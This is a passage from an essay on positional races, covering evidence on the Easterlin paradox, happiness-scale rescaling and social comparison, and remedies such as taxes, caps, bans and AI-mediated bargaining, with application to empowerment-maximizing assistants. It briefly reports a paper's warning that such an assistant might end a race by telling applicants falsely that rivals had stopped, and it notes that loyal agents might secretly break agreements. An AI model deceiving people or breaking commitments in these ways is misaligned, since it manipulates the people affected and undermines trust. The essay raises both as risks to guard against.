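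Critics deny that the paradox exists. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued that life satisfaction does rise as countries get richer, and that earlier studies had missed this partly because survey questions had changed. Japan was the classic example of a country that got much richer without getting happier, but its surveys had changed the wording of the question several times. They compared only years with the same wording and found that satisfaction had risen during the years of rapid growth.

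Easterlin replied that the critics were mixing up short-term and long-term changes. Happiness falls in recessions and rises in recoveries, so a study that begins in a slump and ends in a boom will find that happiness grows with income, even if the long-run trend is flat. Easterlin and O'Connor (2025) repeat this argument in *The Easterlin Paradox*.

Some critics still dispute the Easterlin paradox. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, found a considerable correlation between economic growth and changes in happiness across 118 series of survey results from 48 countries. Each series had at least ten surveys over at least 20 years, which should reduce the influence of booms and slumps. O'Connor's latest review, *The Easterlin Paradox* (2026), defends the paradox but acknowledges that not everyone accepts it.

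The pattern also differs between countries. Prati and Senik cite World Happiness Report figures in which average life satisfaction has been flat in most rich countries and in some fast-growing ones, such as India and Bangladesh, but not in China or in Central and Eastern Europe. If comparison cancelled all gains from growth, life satisfaction should have been flat there too.

Happiness can stay flat as incomes rise even if people don't get used to having more or compare themselves with others. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues (2018) found that recessions reduce well-being more than equal amounts of growth increase it. Suppose each percentage point of growth adds 1 unit of happiness and each point of decline removes 2. An economy that grows by 6 percent and then shrinks by 3 percent ends up almost 3 percent richer but no happier. In that case, people need steadier incomes or a savings buffer.

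The expected rise may also often be too small to detect. If incomes triple, the pattern in Killingsworth's data predicts an increase of about 2 points out of 100, or 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The old American polls had between 1,000 and 4,200 respondents each, and the change between two typical polls has a margin of error of almost 0.2. So a flat trend in everyday feelings might not be a paradox. This explanation works less well for questions about life as a whole, because people's answers to those vary more with income.

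### Does a seven still mean a seven?

So far, we have taken people's answers at face value. But people judge for themselves what a 7 out of 10 means, so two people who both rate their lives at 7 may not feel the same. Researchers have raised two separate objections. The steps between the numbers may be unequal, and the meaning of the whole scale may change over time.

To see why unequal steps matter, suppose everyone in a town is "pretty happy" one year, and the next year half are "very happy" and half are "not too happy". If both steps are the same size, average happiness hasn't changed. If the step up to "very happy" is larger, the average has risen, and if the step down to "not too happy" is larger, it has fallen. We can't tell from the answers which of these is true.

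Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, proved that in large samples, stretching the scale without changing the order of the answers can nearly always reverse which of two groups is happier on average. Whether the Easterlin paradox exists depends on whether happiness in the population follows a bell curve or a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of very happy people. In a companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, they checked nine famous findings, including the paradox and the effect of disability on happiness. None of them held without an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

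But a reversal may require a bizarre scale, such as one where the step from 9 to 10 is many times larger than the step from 5 to 6. Fabian (2024) notes that different assumptions about the steps can flip many findings but not all. In *Measuring the unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur tested how people use such scales and found that the steps are only slightly unequal. They also recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers. The effects usually kept the same sign, but their relative sizes often changed considerably.

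This makes it harder to estimate how wasteful a race would be. We can be fairly confident that richer neighbours tend to make people less satisfied, because that concerns only the direction of the effect. But the share of a raise that other people's raises cancel is a ratio of two effects, and slightly unequal steps on the satisfaction scale can distort that ratio. Luttmer's finding that the two effects were about equal is therefore much less secure than the finding that neighbours' earnings matter.

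The other objection is that people may become stricter judges as life improves. The polling firm Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom. The best life that an American could imagine in 1959 didn't include cheap flights or a hip replacement. If people keep moving the top of the ladder upwards, they could become much more satisfied and still report standing on the same rung. Prati and Senik call this "rescaling", and write it as

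reported score = (h − k) / d

where *h* is real satisfaction, measured on the original scale, *k* is how far the whole scale has moved up and *d* is how much it has stretched. Someone whose real satisfaction is 8 reports 6 if the scale has moved up by 2, and about 7.3 if it has stretched by 10 percent.

To estimate the change, Prati and Senik compared what people said at the time with what they remembered later, an approach Caspar Kaiser had pioneered in 2022. In 1959, Americans placed themselves at an average of 6.58 on the ladder. Five years later, a new sample placed their 1959 lives at 5.92. If the second group remembered 1959 correctly, they must have been using a stricter scale.

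Some of the gap could come from faulty memory, so Prati and Senik asked more than 1,600 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to say where they had stood in the first interview. People remembered being 0.12 points lower than they had reported, although the way they used the ladder had hardly had time to change. Prati and Senik subtracted this error from each five-year gap and linked the gaps into a series that ended in 2008.

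The reported scores show no clear trend once one allows for changes in the data source, but the corrected series rises steeply. Americans' satisfaction roughly doubled between 1959 and 2008 if the scale only moved up, and rose to about two and a half times its original level if the scale only stretched. National income per person nearly tripled over the same period.

These results depend heavily on how accurately people remember their feelings. By my arithmetic from the published figures, the upward shift would disappear if people rated their lives five years ago about three-quarters of a point lower than they would have at the time. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 points and still found a clear increase. They also showed that people misremember their income by about the same amount after one year as after two. But five years is longer than either of those periods, and a salary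 is easier to remember than a feeling.

Easterlin explained the low ratings of the past differently. He thought people remember how little they had and judge it by what they now expect, without recalling how they felt. People in nearly every country and age group also expect to be happier in the future, although average happiness barely changes. This suggests a general belief in progress that could distort memories as well as forecasts.

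In one of Prati and Senik's checks, a British survey of 990 people, events such as getting a new job or paying off a debt explained at least 10 percent of the variation in the corrected measure over a year, compared with 3 percent for reported satisfaction. But the corrected change essentially compares two answers from the same interview. Someone who has just found work may give last year a low score because they know they were unemployed then. This is Easterlin's explanation, so the check can't distinguish it from Prati and Senik's.

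The results from bad times are more persuasive. Germans reported slightly higher satisfaction in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in the years before, but in 2022 they remembered 2020 as a worse year. Ukrainians reported the same average satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but the corrected measure fell by almost two points. It seems more likely that people lowered their standard for a good life than that the war made no difference. However, the two Ukrainian polls interviewed different people, and millions had left the country in between.

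Prati and Senik say that the hedonic treadmill probably operates alongside the process they describe, and that the truth lies somewhere between a flat line and a doubling. That conclusion is reasonable, and it makes flat averages weak evidence that growth did people no good.

Rescaling could also affect the studies of comparison. Someone who discovers how well their neighbours live may raise their idea of the best possible life and give their own life a lower score without feeling any worse. Luttmer argues that changes in how people define happiness don't explain the effect of neighbours' earnings. In the Californian experiment, the low-paid employees were more likely to plan to look for another job, which is harder to explain by rescaling.

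### Losses that a count of options would miss

The flat trend in happiness is probably the most popular evidence that economic life is a pointless race, but it is among the weakest. The studies of neighbours, colleagues and tax records are much better evidence. They support a real comparison effect, but none gives a reliable estimate of how much of everyone's gain it would cancel. The Swedish lottery results and the differences between countries make me doubt that adaptation and comparison together cancel the whole gain.

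People can also gain options without reporting more happiness. Americans in 2008 lived longer and had more schooling than Americans in 1959, which gave them more options whether or not they reported being happier.

The evidence on pay disclosure suggests one way assistants might start or speed up a race. An assistant trying to raise its user's salary has good reason to find out what similar people earn and tell the user. That could help underpaid users find better jobs, and it might push employers to pay more fairly. But if every assistant keeps its user informed about who is ahead, some users will always be below the median and get bad news.

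An empowerment measure would miss this harm. When a neighbour gets a raise or a website reveals a colleague's salary, a person can still do everything they could do the day before, so their empowerment, measured in bits, doesn't fall. Even an assistant that protected the options of everyone around its user would count the lost satisfaction as zero.

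## What could stop many assistants from racing on their users' behalf?

Most of the waste in a race comes from contestants' efforts to get ahead of each other. To reduce it, designers could change what assistants aim for, authorities could change the rules of the contest, or the contestants could agree to hold back. Researchers and governments have tried versions of all three, but apparently never on rival assistants that each maximize their own user's options.

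### Adding the bystander's options to the user's

The simplest change is to have an assistant maximize its user's empowerment plus the bystander's, which is called joint empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in Disempower-Grid, their set of small simulated worlds, using 110 layouts in which a player had to pick up a key before entering a goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only its user disempowered the bystander. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of those 106 and didn't change significantly in the rest.

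Bystanders also scored more points under the joint objective, but users scored significantly fewer. The drop may be smaller elsewhere, because these layouts seem to involve unusually sharp conflict. The user-only assistant disempowered the bystander in 96 percent of them, compared with 27 to 56 percent in the main experiment. Yang and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much weight each person should get, and that an assistant with many bystanders would need to know what each of them can do.

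Another weakness of adding up bits in a race is that the total is the same whether two people have one bit each or one of them has both. The total doesn't change in the credential game either, where two people compete for one prize. Each has 0.32 bits whichever credentials they hold, so the total stays at 0.64 whether one overtakes the other or both end up with the costly credential.

### Protecting people with few options

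*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, replaces the simple sum with a measure that penalizes inequality:

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is one person's power in bits, and the sum is over everyone the assistant affects. The number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure favors people who have little power. To find I, the assistant takes the probability that the person could attain each goal they might have and raises it to an exponent (the paper suggests 2). It then adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can attain any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits, as in the hallway with eight doors.

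With ξ = 1, two people get these scores:

| Power of each person, in bits | P |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | −0.32 |
| 10 and 0 | −0.001 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 |

If one person goes from 1 bit to 2 by taking the other's only bit, P falls from 0 to −0.32. Even raising the first person to a million bits wouldn't bring P back to 0. An assistant that maximized P would therefore avoid a gain in rank that took this much from someone else. But P rises if the first person gains a bit and the second loses nothing.

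The paper proves more generally that no gain to *k* other people who start with one bit each can make up for taking someone's last bit, as long as *k* is no more than 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1 that protects a person against one other, and with ξ = 10 against 1,023. Protecting one person against eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. Heitzig and Potham (2025) suggested a value of 1 in an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, because they didn't want the robot to concentrate power in a few hands.

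This protects options that people can count on, but does little to protect slim chances. In the example of the eight equally good applicants for one post, each can get the post with a probability of one in eight, or go without it for certain, so I is log2(1 + 1/64), or about 0.02 of a bit, and P for the group is −2.98. If an assistant makes one applicant certain to win, that person has 1 bit, the other seven have none, and P rises to −2.91, even though seven people have lost their chance of the job. P rises because squaring makes eight small chances count for much less than one certainty. It falls only if ξ is about 9 or more.

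If all eight assistants maximized P, at least they wouldn't race, because they would have the same objective. They could draw lots to choose the winner and skip the polishing.

Another gap arises because the measure averages rivals' behavior over all the goals they might have. In the credential game, suppose the assistant considers each person equally likely to want to win or to lose. Someone who wants to win takes the high credential. Half the time the rival also takes it and they flip a coin, and otherwise the rival takes the low one and loses. The assistant therefore puts each person's chance of winning, if they want to, at three-quarters. But there is only one prize, so if both want it, each has a chance of one half. Measured options again exceed realized options, and adding them up more fairly doesn't fix this.

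Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they didn't investigate how people influence each other's power, and recommend studying it with game theory and experiments. They also warn that their assistant might end a race by misleading people, if those people would do better believing something false about each other. For instance, it could tell every applicant that the others had stopped polishing their applications. They suggest penalizing the assistant for creating such false beliefs.

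It is also unclear who would want such an assistant. A job seeker wants the job, and an assistant that gave strangers equal weight might advise leaving it to someone with fewer options. In the ten-person contest, when only one assistant held back, its user got nothing. Joint empowerment and P are therefore better suited to an organization that already serves everyone in the contest, such as a school or a public employment agency. Individual buyers would probably choose an assistant that favored them, unless the law limited what such an assistant could do.

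### Taxing the race

Robert Frank's remedy for positional races is a progressive tax on consumption. Households would report their income and savings and pay tax on the difference, minus a basic allowance, at rates that rise with spending. Suppose a rich family has budgeted a million dollars for an extension and faces a 100 percent rate on its last dollars of spending. The million would now buy an extension half the size, and the rest would go to the government. If the neighbours cut back in the same way, they all keep their rank with smaller houses.

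The contest with ten applicants for a job worth 100 shows why taxing effort can work even though making effort cheaper didn't. Each applicant originally makes 9 units of effort, at a cost of 1 per unit, and nets 1. If the government adds a tax of 1 per unit, each makes only 4.5 units. Each still pays 9 and nets 1, but half of that payment is now tax. The government can return the 45 it collects in equal shares, which raises each applicant's net to 5.5.

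A tax on effort would also restrain assistants that ignore their users' tiredness, because it would leave those users less money to spend later. When every assistant counted only half the burden of effort, each user put in 18 units of effort and had a net loss of 8. A tax of 0.5 per unit would bring effort back to 9 units and, with the revenue returned, give each user a net gain of 1.

However, the government has to know what to tax and how much. Consumption is fairly easy to measure, but nobody can measure how many evenings an applicant spends preparing for interviews. Frank's tax also exempts savings, so it wouldn't discourage Chinese parents from saving to outdo other parents, at least until they spent the money.

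Setting the tax rate is difficult even for schooling, where we have some evidence. If 30 percent of the 7.9 percent return to a year of school is signaling, as the Norwegian study estimated, the right tax is about 2.4 percent of later pay. With Caplan's estimate of 80 percent, it is about 6.3 percent. A government that chose the wrong rate could leave most of the race in place or discourage useful learning.

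To deal with this kind of uncertainty, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) propose, in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, payments that depend partly on the gap between what someone does and the market average, and partly on an overall outcome that everyone can observe. The first part would suit a race. Suppose each of the ten applicants pays 1 for every unit of effort above the average of the other nine, and receives 1 for every unit below it. All ten then cut their effort to 4.5 units. Because they are all at the average, nobody pays anything, and each nets 5.5. The government wouldn't have to collect and return 45, but it would still have to measure everyone's effort.

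Other critics object to the aim of the tax. In *Assume the Positional* (2006), the psychologist Todd Kashdan and the economist Daniel Klein doubted that rank matters to people as much as Frank claims and, like Nozick, pointed out that people don't all have to compete in the same ranking. On this view, taxing people for getting ahead treats envy as a legitimate grievance and gives power to politicians who have rivalries of their own.

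In a reply to them and elsewhere, Frank has pointed to the material losses, such as missing out on a place at a good school. Governments also have to tax something, and taxing spending that harms others is better than taxing useful work.

That answer is convincing for houses and school places, but not for lost esteem, and a tax on all spending above an allowance can't separate the two. The tax would also fall on a rich family's medical bills and music lessons, unless the government exempted each.

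### Limiting the number of attempts

A cap is simpler than a tax because nobody has to set a price. If nobody in the ten-person contest may make more than 5 units of effort, each makes 5 and nets 5. A cap of 12 has no effect, since each would make only 9 anyway. But if assistants halve the cost of effort, everyone wants to make 18 units, and the cap of 12 leaves each with a net of 4 instead of 1. So a cap that seems too high today could be useful once effort gets cheaper.

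The US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has introduced such a cap. NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 applications in one round. It limited each lead researcher to six applications per calendar year, starting with the September 25, 2025 deadline, and expected the limit to affect relatively few people. It also said it would not regard applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas.

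Applications have since reached record numbers. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), the agency reviewed 33,640 applications for its May 2026 round. By September it had more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, with the small-business deadlines still to come. To handle the volume, reviewers will discuss only 30 to 35 percent of applications in most meetings, instead of the usual 50 percent or so. As on Freelancer.com, each application gets less attention as the number of applications grows.

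This doesn't prove that the cap failed, since there might have been even more applications without it. The cap stops one researcher from submitting 40 applications, but it doesn't stop thousands of others from going from two to four. Researchers also had other reasons to apply more often. More of them have to try again when fewer get funding, and the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) found that the number of grants awarded fell in fiscal year 2025 and again in 2026.

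NIH has also considered capping how many research project grants one person can hold at the same time, which is the subject of its *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). A cap would remove the reason for well-funded researchers to keep applying and leave more grants for others. It would also stop some of the best researchers from expanding their work, which could be a loss if their next project is better than someone else's first.

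Applicants limited to six attempts may polish each one more. Some funders, including the British Academy, discourage this by drawing lots among proposals that pass a quality threshold, so polish beyond that threshold doesn't improve a proposal's chances. But a lottery rewards applicants for submitting more proposals, so it works best combined with a cap.

### Banning the help

In July 2021 China went much further, barring companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects during the nine years of compulsory education. It also banned such classes at weekends and during school holidays. The government wanted to reduce the pressure on children and the cost to parents. According to the education ministry, the number of companies offering these classes in person fell from 124,000 to fewer than 5,000 in little more than a year.

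But the number of companies is a poor measure of how much tutoring children get. Soon after the ban, the ministry warned about tutors posing as housekeepers and groups of parents sharing the cost of a private teacher. News reports described families paying more per hour for secret lessons than they had for legal ones. In 2023 the government introduced fines of up to 100,000 yuan for illegal tutoring, which suggests the practice was still common.

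Parents had good reason to evade the ban, because it didn't change what they were competing for. Children still had to take the entrance exam for academic high schools, which don't have room for everyone. Rich families can more easily pay for a tutor at home, so the ban may have made the contest less fair even if it reduced total spending. Similarly, South Korea banned most private tutoring in 1980, but illegal lessons continued, and the Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2000.

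AI tutors would be even harder to ban. An inspector can find a classroom, and sometimes a teacher posing as a housekeeper, but not a program on a family's laptop. China's rules did try to restrict apps that answer homework questions from a photograph. Such a ban might work against large app companies, but families could still use a general assistant for the same purpose. Banning AI tutors would also take away their teaching, and a good AI tutor could help most the children whose parents could never afford a human one.

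### Could assistants make a deal?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining is easy enough. A factory could pay its neighbours to put up with smoke, or they could pay it to stop. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them often takes more time and money than the deal is worth. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could greatly reduce the time and money needed. In a research plan for ARIA, a British government funding agency, Obadia (2026) imagines agents that negotiate and verify on people's behalf with little effort or expense.

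*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the most detailed version of this idea. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a price for accepting a factory's extra emissions. In another, a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area, and the homeowners can form a bargaining club to stop any one of them from holding out for an absurd sum. Each privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these into a single offer to the developer.

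Such a deal could leave everyone in a race better off, but it also makes cheating very profitable. If the ten applicants agree to put in just 1 unit of effort each, the employer still fills the job and each applicant nets 9 instead of 1. But an applicant who secretly puts in 21 units wins 70 percent of the time and nets 49 on average, while the nine who kept their word net 2.3 each.

Krier suggests automatic escrow, in which a third party holds money until everyone has kept their promises. To deter cheating, each applicant's deposit would have to be more than 40, the amount a cheat gains. If cheats are caught only half the time, the deposit would have to be more than 80, while the chance of getting the job is worth 10. Few unemployed people could afford that much.

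Some kinds of effort are also easier to verify than others. A website can count applications, but it can't tell how many evenings someone spent practising for the interview, so people who promised to send fewer applications might prepare harder for each one. Shahidi and colleagues emphasize the problem of fake identities. If ten people agree to draw lots and one of them registers five times, that person holds five of the 14 tickets. Possible defences include digital identity documents and iris scans that show each account belongs to a different human, but these need mass adoption and may reduce people's privacy.

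Even if every member keeps the agreement, outsiders can undermine it. If ten applicants each put in 1 unit of effort, an eleventh outside the agreement can put in about 22 units and net 47. The agreement therefore has to include everyone who might apply, which is possible for the pupils of one school but very difficult for an online job open to applicants worldwide.

Employers and customers are outsiders too. Employers lose nothing if applicants cut back on effort that only polishes their applications. But when medical students agree to study less, their future patients get worse care. An agreement among companies to compete less is usually an illegal cartel, and easier bargaining would help cartels form.

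The parties also need to know who starts with which right. If families in San Gimignano had paid each other not to build towers, a family with no interest in towers could have announced plans for one just to collect the money. If the neighbours had instead held a right not to be overshadowed, the builder would have had to pay them. Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle who starts with which right, that this is a choice for democratic politics, and that the choice affects who ends up richer. Krier thinks the state must still enforce contracts.

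An empowerment-maximizing assistant might be a poor negotiator. A promise to hold back removes some of the user's options, and the benefit comes only from how others respond. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* argues that a robot maximizing ordinary empowerment would have no reason to make binding commitments, because it doesn't model what people believe about its future behavior. An assistant that maximized P would make some commitments, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. The argument concerns promises to the people an assistant helps, but failing to model others' beliefs would also be a handicap in dealing with rivals.

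Krier also expects providers to compete for customers by making agents that are loyal to their users. A loyal agent should join a deal that benefits its user, but also break it if it can do so safely. The more loyal the agents are, the more the deal depends on outside enforcement.

Agents might do better with a central matching system than with promises. Shahidi and colleagues discuss an algorithm called deferred acceptance, in which applicants rank jobs and employers rank applicants. The algorithm first proposes every applicant to their favorite employer. Employers provisionally keep the best candidates they have room for and reject the rest, who go to their next choice. This continues until no rejected applicant has a choice left. Applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences. Ranking thousands of jobs is too much work for a person, but an agent that knew its user's tastes could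 do it.

Such a system would remove most of the reason to flood employers with applications, and it could prevent ten assistants from sending their users after the same two vacancies. It wouldn't create more good jobs, though. Applicants would still compete for a high place in the employers' rankings, so the race for credentials would continue.

Where a central system isn't practical, Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to charge fees or set limits so that sending something becomes a signal of interest again. A reader commenting on Krier's essay made the related point that some friction is useful, because people who make the effort to overcome it show how much they want something. Paying a fee is a less precise signal than writing a careful letter, since it also depends on how much money people have.

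### Would people pay for everyone to stop?

All these remedies could do harm if authorities applied them to something people are glad to have. People might buy an assistant only because others have one, so their paying for it doesn't prove that they benefit. To find out, we need to know how much they would pay for everyone, themselves included, to give it up.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked this about social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Their later policy paper, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), describes the experiment, which involved more than 1,000 American college students. Students first said how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The researchers then picked an offer at random, and students could receive it only if they had asked for no more than that amount,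 which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Students also said how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, for all participants at their university to deactivate together.

| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To users, if others keep using it | $55 | $47 |
| To users, if some others also stop | $39 | $37 |
| To users, compared with everyone stopping | −$24 | −$6 |
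| To users and non-users, compared with everyone stopping | −$43 | −$9 |

The first row suggests that students benefit a great deal from the apps, but the third shows that the average user would pay to have everyone, including themselves, go without them. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Users who wished the platform didn't exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out (76 percent of them on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok).

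For comparison, only 5 percent of respondents said they would prefer a world without maps apps, so students weren't just complaining about technology in general.

The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average user would pay only $6 and fewer than half of users would pay anything. Even for TikTok, only 33 percent of users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, although about 60 percent put a negative value on it in the experiment. A month's break on one campus may be more attractive than losing the app for good. All the participants were students, who may worry more than older people about being left out.

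The same two questions would work for AI assistants. In the ten-person contest, when everyone has an assistant that charges a fee of 0.5, each user nets 0.5. A user who gave up their assistant alone would net nothing, so they would need a payment of 0.5 to do it. If all ten gave up their assistants, each would net 1, so each would pay up to 0.5 for that to happen. Judged by the first question alone, the assistants look useful, even though all ten users would be better off if nobody had one.

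Each question should cover one use of an assistant. An assistant that writes unnecessary cover letters may also teach its user Spanish, and someone asked to give up both might refuse because of the Spanish. Researchers could instead ask what job seekers would pay for a month in which nobody in their field used AI to apply. They should ask employers too, since employers have to read the letters but might lose something if applicants stopped sending them.

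A negative answer wouldn't necessarily justify a ban. Many students in the experiment valued the apps even when they considered everyone stopping together, and Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad restrictions on adults make sense. They prefer rules against features that make life worse for non-users, because such features let a company raise demand for its product without improving it. A company selling AI assistants could do the same by constantly reminding people that their rivals already have one.

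They also suggest voluntary agreements within a group, such as a campus that sets hours without social media. Some of them founded Nomo, a company that organizes collective breaks, so they have a commercial interest in this solution, and they say it is still unclear whether many people will take it up. A school could try something similar with AI by having pupils write their application essays in a supervised room. Nobody would need to trust the others' promises, and pupils could still use their assistants to learn.
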